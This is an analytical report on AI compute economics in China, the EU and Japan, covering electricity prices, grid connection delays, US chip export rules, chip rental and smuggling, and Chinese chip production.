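Electricity isn't always a larger share of the cost with older chips. The earlier model that Epoch AI built on used Nvidia's H100, the generation before the GB200, and its estimate was $10.8 million per MW a year. The same electricity bill would be about 5% of that, because the older systems, bought new at those prices, cost more for each kilowatt they draw. ChinaTalk's price for the H200, another older Nvidia chip, supports this, at about $44,000 per kilowatt for a complete server.

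Once a company has bought its chips, the purchase price is spent whether or not they run, so electricity becomes one of the main factors in whether they are worth running. In the last row, electricity makes up about a quarter of the remaining cost, and China's saving compared with the EU rises to 11%. Cheap power can therefore keep old chips profitable for longer, which matters most to a company that can't easily replace them.

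### Why some estimates are much higher

Industry sources in China often give electricity a far larger share. Jiemian's *When power meets computing* cites brokerage estimates that it accounts for more than half of a data centre's operating costs, and a China Mobile manager in Karamay told Shanghai Daily, in an article carried by City News Service, that it could be up to 80%. These figures are compatible with Epoch AI's because operating costs exclude the purchase of chips and buildings. Without those two items, electricity would be roughly 60% of the remaining cost in Epoch AI's model. A small error in the estimated price of the equipment would change that percentage considerably, but electricity would still be a large part of operating costs and a small part of total cost.

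The model is harder to reconcile with the statement by Baidu's finance chief that power can make up about 35% of inference costs. Electricity at Epoch AI's site would have to cost about 60 cents per kWh to reach that share, more than three times the highest Japanese price above. Baidu may have counted only part of the cost of its hardware, or used chips that it had largely paid off. Halving the price of power would lower total cost by 17.5% if power's share were 35%, but by only 3.5% if it were 7%. Xie's premise that electricity is the largest cost of AI services is equally hard to reconcile with the model.

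Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that Ulanqab's electricity prices can save a 1 GW data centre 5 billion yuan (about $740 million) a year. Caixin Global estimates that such a site uses 8.8 billion kWh a year, so the saving would be 0.57 yuan per kWh. To save that much, the site would have to be paying about 0.9 yuan per kWh elsewhere. That is possible in Shanghai, where City News Service gives a price above 1 yuan. But Caixin Global's *Chinese Tech Giants Struggle to Power AI Data Center Boom* (2025) put prices outside the subsidised regions at just over 0.6 yuan, which would make the saving about half as large. Even the full 5 billion yuan would be less than a tenth of the yearly cost of Epoch AI's site.

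The effect on the price of a token is even smaller. Generating a million tokens takes about 0.1 to 0.3 kWh, according to Hu Rong in Caixin Global's *Expert Calls for Electricity-Computing Integration to Build China's AI Edge* (2026). Hu, who runs a research institute of the grid company China Southern Power Grid, regards this as a cost advantage for China's green power hubs. At average industrial prices, the electricity for a million tokens costs only 0.4 to 1.1 cents more in the EU than in China. Mistral charges about 40 cents per million tokens for Large 4 on the blended measure, so paying the Chinese power price would save it at most 3% of that.

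On Hu's figures, cheap power can explain only a tiny part of the price gap between DeepSeek and comparable models. Jiemian says that cheap power is one reason for the success of Chinese models abroad, and gives the example of DeepSeek charging $0.42 per million tokens when comparable models charge about $15. Even at the highest Japanese price, the electricity for those tokens would cost less than 6 cents.

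## What do data centres pay for electricity in China, the EU and Japan, and how soon can they get it?

Compared with China, large industrial customers pay about 50% more for electricity in the EU and roughly 60% to 120% more in Japan. Prices also vary widely within each region. In 2025, medium-sized French factories paid about the Chinese average, while a data centre in Shanghai can pay nearly as much as one in Tokyo. New sites wait seven to ten years for a grid connection in Europe's established hubs, five to ten years around Tokyo, and at least three to five years in one of the main Chinese hub areas.

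### Three prices for the same electricity

The wholesale price is what generators receive on an exchange. Most industrial customers pay the delivered price, which adds grid charges, taxes, levies and the supplier's margin. A very large user can also negotiate its own price, often through a long-term contract with a particular power plant. Comparisons between countries often go wrong because they use different kinds of price for different countries.

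The EU's wholesale electricity price averaged about $95 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in 2025, or 9.5 US cents per kWh, the highest of the markets compared in the IEA's *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage*. It was 25% above Japan's, which implies about 7.6 cents there. But most large Japanese customers pay more for delivered electricity than the IEA's industrial averages of 11.5 cents in the EU and 7.7 cents in China.

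China's electricity price advantage over Europe used to be smaller. In 2019, before the energy crisis of 2022, EU industrial prices were only about 20% above Chinese ones, according to the IEA (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025).

### Exemptions and differences inside the EU

The IEA's figure is for industries such as metals and chemicals, which often get relief from taxes and levies. *Electricity cost assessment for industrial consumers*, a study published by the Dutch government, compares what companies in several European countries effectively paid in 2025. Medium-sized industrial users paid €71 to €74 per MWh (about 8 US cents per kWh) in France and around €190 (21 cents) in Germany and the UK. The largest users in Germany and the UK paid less than half that, partly because of exemptions.

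Data centres do not qualify for all of this relief. One of the main schemes repays factories for the carbon costs that generators pass on in the price of power. Under the EU's 2020 rules, it covers only listed sectors, including aluminium, steel and paper, but not data centres. A German data centre may therefore pay well above the EU average for energy-intensive industry. If it paid 21 cents, a Chinese site at average prices would cost about 10% less per year in Epoch AI's cost model, instead of 3%. That price is probably too high for a site of several hundred megawatts, which would connect to the high-voltage grid and pay lower network charges than a medium-sized factory.

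France's 2025 price was nearly the same as China's, partly because a scheme called ARENH required the state-owned company EDF to sell some of its nuclear output at a fixed price. Strategic Energy (2025) reports an estimate by Spanish industry that heavy users in France could buy 62% of their power this way at €42 per MWh. Spanish users paid 2.5 times as much as French ones and 34% more than German ones. ARENH expired at the end of 2025, so French customers are now more exposed to market prices.

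Cheap power also attracts data centres to the Nordic countries. The Next Web's *63% of Europe's new data centre capacity* (2026) reports that companies renting out AI computing signed contracts for 420 MW in Europe in the second quarter of 2026, up from 89 MW a year earlier. The property firm CBRE found that the increase was concentrated in the Nordic countries and attributed this to cheaper renewable power. However, OpenAI put investments in Norway and the UK on hold because of high electricity prices, according to a study by the think tank Interface cited in Hajdari's *Europe is hungry for AI data centres* (2026).

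### What Japan's utilities charge

Air Liquide's price index is the best available guide to delivered electricity prices in Japan. It adds up each regional utility's energy charge, fixed charge, fuel adjustment and renewable energy surcharge. Factories that separate gases from air, as Air Liquide's do, run day and night, so their pattern of power use is probably similar to a data centre's.

The surcharge makes a noticeable difference. Air Liquide publishes one version of the index with a surcharge of 0.76 yen per kWh and another with the full 3.80 yen. Japan grants the lower rate to businesses that use a lot of electricity relative to their sales. Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, so a company that sells it would probably struggle to qualify. These were the prices in June 2026, before consumption tax, converted at the exchange rate used above for Japan:

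| Utility area | With reduced surcharge, yen per kWh | With full surcharge, yen per kWh | With full surcharge, US cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hokkaido | 23.11 | 26.15 | 16.7 |
| Tokyo | 22.35 | 25.39 | 16.2 |
| Chubu (Nagoya) | 21.04 | 24.08 | 15.4 |
| Tohoku | 20.63 | 23.67 | 15.1 |
| Hokuriku | 20.00 | 23.04 | 14.7 |
| Chugoku (Hiroshima) | 17.78 | 20.82 | 13.3 |
| Kansai (Osaka) | 16.04 | 19.08 | 12.2 |
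| Kyushu | 15.92 | 18.96 | 12.1 |

In Epoch AI's model, these prices would make a Chinese site about 4% cheaper per year than one in Kyushu and 7% cheaper than one in Tokyo. The 18.5 cents used earlier is a price for businesses in general, and large data centres should pay less.

Wholesale prices also differ between regions, but by less. They averaged 13.66 yen in Tokyo and 10.86 yen in Kyushu in the year to March 2025, according to Japan's electricity market regulator.

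Large data centres in Japan also do not receive a subsidy that smaller customers get. Mitsuuroko Green Energy (2026), an electricity retailer, lists government discounts for summer 2026 of 3.5 yen per kWh for low-voltage customers and 1.8 yen for high-voltage ones. Customers supplied at 20,000 volts or more, the class that includes large data centres, get no discount.

An individual contract may not be cheaper than the standard tariff. The Tokyo utility TEPCO wants to help large data centres with sites, permits and power supply and charge them a premium on their electricity, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社's report *东京电力拟投入超10万亿日元扩建AI电力基建，招揽全球科技巨头落地* (2026). Customers would therefore pay more to get electricity sooner. The company that owns a data centre building often has little reason to resist the premium, because in the usual contract for large customers it passes on the utility's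 bill unchanged, as the Japan Data Center Council (2026), an industry association, told a government working group.

### Western and eastern China

Hu Rong, the grid company researcher cited above, puts the price of electricity in China at 0.3 to 0.7 yuan per kWh, or about 4 to 10 cents, according to Caixin Global. Electricity is cheapest in the north and west. In Zhongwei, a desert city in Ningxia, the state-owned generator Datang is building solar and wind farms to supply data centres at 0.36 yuan, or about 5 cents. According to Zhao, Fan and Han's *China’s AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*, this is about 20% below the local average, which would be about 0.45 yuan, or 6.7 cents. Prices of around 5 cents are thus special rates even in some of the cheap regions.

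Prices are much higher in eastern cities. Shanghai's price of more than 1 yuan, or about 15 cents, is above the EU's industrial average and close to the Tokyo tariff. Gordon reports that Baidu's finance chief, Henry He, told investors power costs 25 cents in Beijing or Shanghai and as little as 5 cents in Ningxia and Gansu.

The western figure fits the other evidence, but 25 cents is about 1.7 yuan, more than twice the top of Hu's range. The 25-cent figure may be a peak-hour tariff, and a data centre, which runs at all hours, would pay less than that on average. Figures below 0.4 yuan for China as a whole are also misleading if they come from generators' accounts. Caixin Global's *China Launches First Green Electricity Project for Computing* (2026) reports that the two large nuclear companies received 0.35 to 0.39 yuan per kWh in 2025, but a data centre has to pay for the grid on top of that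 producer's price.

Sources disagree on how much of a developer's work can use power from western China. Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud told Caixin Global that training is moving west for cheap energy while inference is moving east to be near users. China Mobile's manager in Karamay said that the 50-millisecond delay to Shanghai has little effect on most AI applications, according to City News Service. Both men were promoting their own sites. Zhao and colleagues point out that a company can spend more on long-distance data links than it saves on electricity. Training data can be so large that some companies send it west on hard drives.

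### Why Chinese power is cheaper

China burns mostly domestic coal, Japan imports nearly all its fuel, and in Europe gas plants often set the price of electricity. European generators also have to buy carbon permits, which cost an average of about €75 per tonne of CO2 in 2025. A modern gas plant emits roughly 0.37 tonnes per MWh, so the permits add about 3 US cents to the cost of each kWh. In hours when gas sets the market price, this accounts for most of the difference between EU and Chinese industrial prices. China also has a carbon market, but it has given power plants most of their permits free.

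Since 2021, the Chinese government has also kept prices in most coal power contracts within 20% of a benchmark, and it sets the charges for using the grid. This protects customers from sudden increases, but generators can lose money when coal is expensive.

Wind and solar power contribute most in the west, where China has built more than local customers can use. In some western regions, these plants generate power for around 0.1 yuan per kWh, according to Jiemian. Even the data centres with the lowest electricity prices pay three times that, because they also have to pay for the grid and for power when there is no sun or wind. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that Beijing wants data centres in western China partly to use the surplus wind and solar power.

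Local subsidies have also played some part. Inner Mongolia withdrew its electricity subsidies in 2022, Caixin Global reported in 2025, but its city of Ulanqab still offered prices of around 5 cents in 2026. Cheap generation and low local demand therefore probably explain more of the price there than the subsidies did.

### The gas shock of 2026

The disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz temporarily removed nearly 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas (LNG). Rim Intelligence (2026), a Japanese price reporting company, reported that the price of LNG for delivery to north-east Asia rose from around $10.50 per million British thermal units in late February to around $20 by 3 April, then fell to just under $17 within a week.

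Wholesale electricity prices followed, with the IEA reporting an average year-on-year rise of more than 30% for the EU and Japan in the second quarter. The increase was about twice as large in eastern Japan, where monthly figures from the exchange group JPX (2026) show the average price rising from 11.9 to 19.4 yen per kWh, or 63%. In western Japan it rose from 9.3 to 13.6 yen, or 46%.

For customers on standard tariffs, the increase varied widely by region. In Air Liquide's index, the Tokyo price rose by 24% between February and June, the Kansai price by 6%, and the Kyushu price by less than 1%. The Kansai and Kyushu utilities each run several nuclear reactors and burn less gas, while Tokyo's utility, TEPCO, has only one reactor operating. The price difference between these regions is now large enough to matter when a company chooses a site in Japan.

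Electricity prices rose by less than 10% in India, which generates little of its power from gas. China also generates little from gas, so its prices were probably just as well protected. If gas prices fall back, China will lose some of its present advantage over Europe and Japan.

### How long a connection takes

Developers in the EU wait two to ten years for a grid connection, depending on the country, while a data centre takes one to two years to build, according to the IEA's *Overcoming energy constraints is key to delivering on Europe's data centre goals* (2025). The wait averages seven to ten years in the five established hubs of Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. The Interface study found waits of up to 13 years in the most congested places.

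The reasons differ from city to city:

- In Frankfurt, major upgrades to the central grid will not arrive until the 2030s. Across Germany, grid operators are likely to accept only 10% to 15% of applications, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *How investors are managing risk* (2026).
- In Amsterdam the wait is about ten years, and the grid operator TenneT has no further capacity in much of the surrounding province for the next decade. The Netherlands also bans data centres above 70 MW of computing equipment across most of the country.
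- In Dublin, several sources still describe a ban on new connections until 2028, but The Next Web reports that it ended in December 2025. New sites must now have enough generation of their own to cover their full connection, and renewable investment in Ireland must match 80% of their yearly demand.

These waits apply to new sites in crowded places, and a model developer can often build elsewhere. Waits are shorter in Belgium, Spain, Portugal, Italy and most of the Nordic countries, although Denmark paused new connections in 2026 when requests reached 60 GW, more than eight times its peak demand. McGeady and Riess note in *Great Power Competition* that France exported 89 billion kWh more than it imported in 2024. If France kept that electricity, it could supply about a dozen 1 GW sites like the one in Epoch AI's model. Ember's *Grids for data centres* describes the French grid as relatively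 unconstrained.

Some developers may also be able to connect sooner by accepting less certain supply. Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, recommends agreements that give a data centre an early connection if it agrees to cut its electricity use when the grid is short of capacity.

TEPCO Power Grid (2026) maps seven substations around Tokyo, none of them in the city itself, that still have room for large customers. It estimates about five years of construction for a site within 1 to 1.5 kilometres of one of them and about ten years for a site up to 5 or 6 kilometres away. These estimates start from when the construction plan is final and exclude the time needed to obtain land and a route for the cables.

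The company plans to halve these times, but its queue is growing. Applications had reached 15 GW by March 2026, about a quarter of its current peak demand, according to Shulman Advisory's *Japan Data Center Update 17* (2026). The Japanese government wants to give data centres priority access to the grid under certain conditions, Ziegler reported on 3 December in *Japan will den Bau von Rechenzentren mit bevorzugtem Zugang zum Stromnetz beschleunigen* (2026). Some companies hope to avoid the queue by building beside power stations. According to Faisal's *Japan's JERA in Talks With Anthropic and Meta* (2026), JERA, Japan's largest generator, is considering a site of up to 400 MW at its plant in Chiba that could open in 2028.

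Data centres in China are quick to build, but connecting them to the grid can take years there too. Caixin Global reports that construction takes six to twelve months, compared with up to 30 months in Europe, and that a prefabricated centre in Ulanqab can be ready in 100 days. In Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026), Wang Zesen, a researcher at the grid company that serves northern Hebei, near Beijing, says that connecting to a substation of 220 kilovolts or more takes "at least three to five years" even in the fastest case. Data centres already use more than 10% of the electricity in that area, so places with more spare capacity may be faster. On these figures, China is clearly faster than Frankfurt and Amsterdam, but little or no faster than the best sites near Tokyo.

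### What a year of waiting costs

In Epoch AI's model, leaving the servers and networking of a 1 GW site idle for a year would waste $6.2 billion. That is as much as the extra amount an EU site would pay for electricity over 23 years at average EU prices instead of Chinese ones.

Chips also go out of date while they sit unused. The Japan Data Center Council notes that the largest cloud companies replace some equipment after three years, so a year in storage could waste a third of that equipment's useful life.

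Most companies avoid this by ordering chips only when they expect to have power. They then lose customers and research time while they wait, which is harder to measure but may be just as serious. A developer can also rent space in an existing building. CBRE found only 6.4% of capacity vacant in Europe's five main hubs, but expected 19% to be vacant elsewhere by the end of 2026. Not all of that space will suit the dense, hot equipment used for AI.

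### Planned capacity and the forecasts for 2030

Data centre capacity in Europe will reach 13 GW by the end of 2026. The EU wants to triple its own capacity by 2030–2032, but the IEA expects growth of only 70% in Europe between 2024 and 2030, partly because of grid constraints. Ember cites a forecast that data centres in Europe will use 168 billion kWh in 2030, up from 96 billion in 2024.

Japan starts from a much lower level, with 1.1 GW of AI data centre capacity at the end of 2025. That would reach 4.9 GW by 2033 if companies completed every project they have announced. Eight utilities plan to add about 15 GW of substation capacity by the early 2030s, according to Shulman Advisory's *Japan Data Center Update 27* (2026). TEPCO alone hopes to invest 10.2 trillion yen (about $65 billion) over nine years, nearly half of it in the grid. Its plan relies on outside investors and on four working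 reactors, but regulators have not yet cleared that many reactors.

China plans to add 1,500 GW of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, more than the EU's entire installed capacity, Yew and Wen report. About two thirds of it is to be renewable, so its average output will be far below 1,500 GW. Forecasts of how much electricity Chinese data centres will need in 2030 differ by as much as 300 billion kWh:

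| Forecaster | Billion kWh in 2030 | Share of China's electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, main forecast | 500 | – |
| The same academy, if AI grows explosively | 700 | 5.3% |
| Wood Mackenzie | 774 | 6% |
| National Energy Administration | 800 | about 6% |

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. For 2025, the energy administration gives 170 billion kWh for computing centres, while Zhao and colleagues give 196 billion for computing as a whole. Internet data services, a narrower official category, used 49.4 billion kWh in the first half of 2026, according to China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026). The rest of the disagreement comes from different guesses about how fast AI use will grow and how efficient chips will become.

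Which forecast is right matters little for China's total electricity supply. The country used more than 10 trillion kWh in 2025, and its use grows by about 5%, or 500 billion kWh, a year. Across these forecasts, the increase in data centre demand by 2030 would equal seven to fifteen months of that growth. The differences between the forecasts matter much more to grid operators in places like northern Hebei, who have to decide years ahead where to build substations.

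## Which AI chips can developers in China, the EU and Japan obtain?

Developers in the EU and Japan can buy any AI chip that Nvidia and AMD sell. Developers in China can legally import only older models, and Nvidia stopped shipping those in November 2026. American rules issued the same month also limit what Chinese companies can rent abroad. Even so, China has more AI computing than the EU and Japan together. It had about 15% of the world total in 2025, while the EU and Japan each had less than 5%. China's shortage comes mainly from legal restrictions, and its own government causes part of it. Europe and Japan have too few sites with power and too few companies that spend as much as American ones do.

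### The American rules in December 2026

American companies need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to sell advanced chips to China. For most of these chips BIS applies a "presumption of denial", which means that it normally refuses. In January 2026 it made an exception for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case decisions on chips below two limits:

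- A total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The MI325X is just under the limit at 20,900, while the GB200 in Epoch AI's cost model is far above it at about 40,000.
- A memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. This is the rate at which the chip can read its memory.

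The exporter must also show that sales to China will not delay any American order, and it may ship China at most half as many units as it has shipped to American customers. That cap appears to rule out chips designed only for China, such as Nvidia's H20. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The chips pass through the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

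The presumption of denial still applies to Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, and to all advanced chips for data centres that Chinese companies own abroad.

The United States first restricted AI chip sales to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to the fast memory that AI chips need. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration halted exports of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later.

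### What Beijing lets in

The January exception led to few sales at first. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). This was partly because the Chinese government refused most deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware.

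In August, Beijing let in the first H200 AI chips for ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies. The US had allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The companies had few places to put those chips, because US policy is to refuse chips for Chinese-owned sites abroad. Hong Kong might satisfy both governments, since it is outside the mainland but US export law treats it as part of China.

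Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That was 2% of the $107.6 billion in data centre revenue Nvidia announced for the quarter. If the chips were H200s at $25,000 to $35,000 each, Nvidia would have sold about 70,000 to 95,000 of them. They would have about a third of the peak computing power of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. That site was running an estimated 100,000 GB200s in December 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

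On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would ship no more H200 chips to China and had left them out of its forecasts, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Nvidia made this decision without a new ban, so sales could resume if the company and the US and Chinese governments wanted them to.

### Chips bought before the bans

Chinese companies also own chips they imported legally before the rules changed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 that was legal to export to China until October 2023. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the American government halted their export.

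The H20 is much better suited to inference than to training. It has about 80% of the H200's memory bandwidth but only 15% of its computing speed. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so bandwidth often limits how fast it can write. Training depends more on computing speed. A company with many H20s can therefore serve a lot of customers and still struggle to train its next model.

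Cheap electricity helps keep these older chips profitable, as the cost model showed. But their owners can't easily replace them when they fail, and the chips fall further behind with each new generation of American chips.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could legally rent the best American chips as long as the chips stayed outside China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not regard cloud computing as an export, as Wise explains in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to change this, but BIS acted before the bill became law.

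The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. That equals about 760 H200s or 300 GB200s (about four of Nvidia's 72-chip cabinets). DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would be nearly three times the limit.

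The limit applies worldwide, including in Europe and Japan, and linked data centres count as one. Operators that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

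The rule is likely to affect training more than inference. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, which is hard to do below the limit. A company that only uses a trained model to answer customers' requests could spread the work over several small, unconnected sites.

Chinese companies probably rent much more computing abroad than they import. Technopolis News cites a Jefferies forecast that the new rules could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre revenue next year. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were running at less than $10 billion a year last quarter. The comparison is rough, because the forecast may include some lost sales to customers who don't serve China.

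The same article reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, though it doesn't describe the signs. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, said the training may have taken place outside China. If so, it was probably legal at the time, and the developers now have to find another source of chips for their next models. Senator Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

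### Smuggling

On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia had just reinstated as chief executive, told the same Senate committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. Nvidia has an interest in playing the problem down, so his change of position is good evidence that smuggling takes place, but not of its scale.

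Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is also investigating. Huang denied that Nvidia had broken export rules or knowingly diverted chips.

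The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate would be more than Nvidia's licensed sales in the last quarter, but the range is too wide for a firm conclusion. Smuggled chips come without the manufacturer's support, and it is hard to assemble a large training site from small, irregular deliveries.

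### What limits China's own chips

China has aimed since 2014 to lead in every part of the semiconductor supply chain by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. Huawei designs the Ascend line, the most widely used Chinese AI chips, and the Shanghai company SMIC makes them.

**Chipmaking tools.** The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print patterns on silicon with very short-wavelength light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it has never had permission to sell them to China. SMIC uses older machines and prints the most detailed layers in several passes, which is slower and more error-prone. The Netherlands and Japan have joined the American restrictions on chipmaking equipment, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Both countries are therefore helping to limit the supply of chips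 to Chinese developers, who compete with those in the EU and Japan.

**Yield.** This is the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. In a simple model, if defects fall at random, the yield is:

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

AI chips are large, which makes them more likely than small chips to contain a manufacturing defect. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 52% of chips measuring 6.5 square centimetres would work. Doubling the defect rate would reduce that share to 27% and nearly double the cost of making each working chip. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield, the share of its chips that work, had risen to about 40%, from 20% a year earlier.

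An AI chip needs **high-bandwidth memory (HBM)**, which is stacks of fast memory next to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it, and a US rule of December 2024 stopped them from selling the advanced types to China. Chinese chipmakers can use stocks from before the ban or buy from China's CXMT, which began making HBM later than its rivals.

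Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes how many AI chips it makes. In September 2025, people familiar with Huawei's plans told reporters that it intended to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. A die is a single piece of silicon, and each 910C contains two. That same month, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT's memory would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

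| Basis of the estimate | Ascend 910C chips in 2026 | Equal in peak computing power to this many GB200s |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made memory only | 250,000–300,000 | 80,000–95,000 |
| Huawei's plan for the 910C | 600,000 | 190,000 |
| Huawei's plan for all Ascend chips, counted as 910Cs | Up to 800,000 | Up to 250,000 |

The largest figure is about three times the smallest, and much of the difference depends on how much foreign memory Huawei has left. Even the largest would equal only two and a half sites as large as Stargate Abilene was in December 2025.

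Besides Huawei, Chinese suppliers include Cambricon and Moore Threads. In the first half of 2026, Cambricon had revenue of 6.0 billion yuan (about $890 million) and Moore Threads 1.7 billion yuan ($257 million), according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue*. Both companies more than doubled their sales in a year, but their combined revenue for the six months was about the same as Nvidia's data centre business now brings in each day.

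Cambricon faces little competition from Nvidia, so it can charge high prices. Its net profit was 39% of its revenue, so it is not selling its chips cheaply to help Chinese developers.

China used to avoid some of these limits by having chips made abroad. The Taiwanese company TSMC made a large number of Ascend dies for a customer that turned out to be buying for Huawei. American rules now presume that an advanced chip is for AI data centres unless the factory can show otherwise, and the November rule leaves factories fewer ways to show it, according to Morrison Foerster.

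### Europe and Japan can buy but have bought little

No American rule stops companies in Japan or the large EU countries from buying Nvidia's newest chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped imports into Poland and several other EU countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

The table shows where the world's AI computing was in 2025. It covers only large sites that their owners have announced, and Chinese companies in particular may be keeping larger ones secret.

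| Region | Share of world AI computing | A large site or system |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 75% | Stargate Abilene: 100,000 GB200s |
| China | About 15% | China Unicom, Xining: about 23,000 Chinese chips |
| EU | Less than 5% | JUPITER, Germany: about 24,000 Nvidia GH200s |
| Japan | About 4% at most | SoftBank: more than 10,000 Nvidia chips of several generations |

The American and EU shares come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues. China's comes from Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, which covered only a minority of the world's capacity. Japan's is a rough calculation. Japan had 1.1 GW of AI data centre capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by then would need about 30 GW.

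Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that the major AI data centres reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than the single site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. France's planned gigawatt-scale sites will at best match what the leading companies built years earlier.

These shares measure where the chips are located rather than who can use them. A French or Japanese developer can rent chips in Texas, but to do so on a large scale, a Chinese developer now needs a supplier with a licence. European and Japanese developers therefore have access to far more computing power than their own regions contain, if they can pay for it and their customers allow data to leave the country.

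### Why Europe and Japan have so few chips

Delay is part of the reason. A large data centre takes about 42 months from approval to operation in Germany, compared with 24 in the United States, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

But delay can't explain the whole gap. If the world's AI computing doubles every year, a region 18 months behind would have about a third of the computing it would have without the delay. The United States has at least 15 times as much as the EU, so even if the whole EU were as slow as Germany, delay would leave about a fivefold gap unexplained.

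Capital probably explains much of the rest. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026. Europe and Japan have no companies that spend on this scale, and their public computing programmes are much smaller. Weak demand is a weaker explanation, since companies have been signing contracts for AI capacity in Europe at a fast-growing rate. But much of that demand may come from American companies, and a European developer with few customers will find it hard to borrow for its own large site.

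### What an hour of computing costs

Differences in electricity prices should have little effect on the cost of renting a chip. Stargate Abilene needs about 2 kilowatts per GB200, so Epoch AI's 1 GW site would hold about 500,000 of them. By the cost model's figures, one chip would cost about $1.93 an hour at average Chinese electricity prices, $1.99 at EU prices and $1.99 to $2.11 at Japanese prices.

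Actual rents are much higher. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW site with Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month, which implies more than $5 per chip-hour. At that level, rents depend mostly on chip scarcity, and a provider in Germany or Japan can absorb a few extra cents per chip-hour for power.

In March 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that a server with eight H100s rented for 75,000 yuan a month in China, or about $1.80 per chip-hour, down from a peak of 180,000 yuan. Specialist cloud companies in the United States and Europe then charged roughly $2 to $3. China was cheaper mainly because many of its new data centres had few customers, and rents fall close to cost when chips are plentiful. The price is therefore a poor guide to what a Chinese developer would pay for a newer chip in late 2026.

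A developer that has to use Chinese chips pays more for the same amount of computing. At the prices ChinaTalk gives, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 costs $8 million and Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system costs about $2.5 million. Huawei's system has a peak speed of about 300 petaflops and Nvidia's about 180, where one petaflop is a million billion operations per second. So Huawei's system costs about $27,000 per petaflop and Nvidia's about $14,000.

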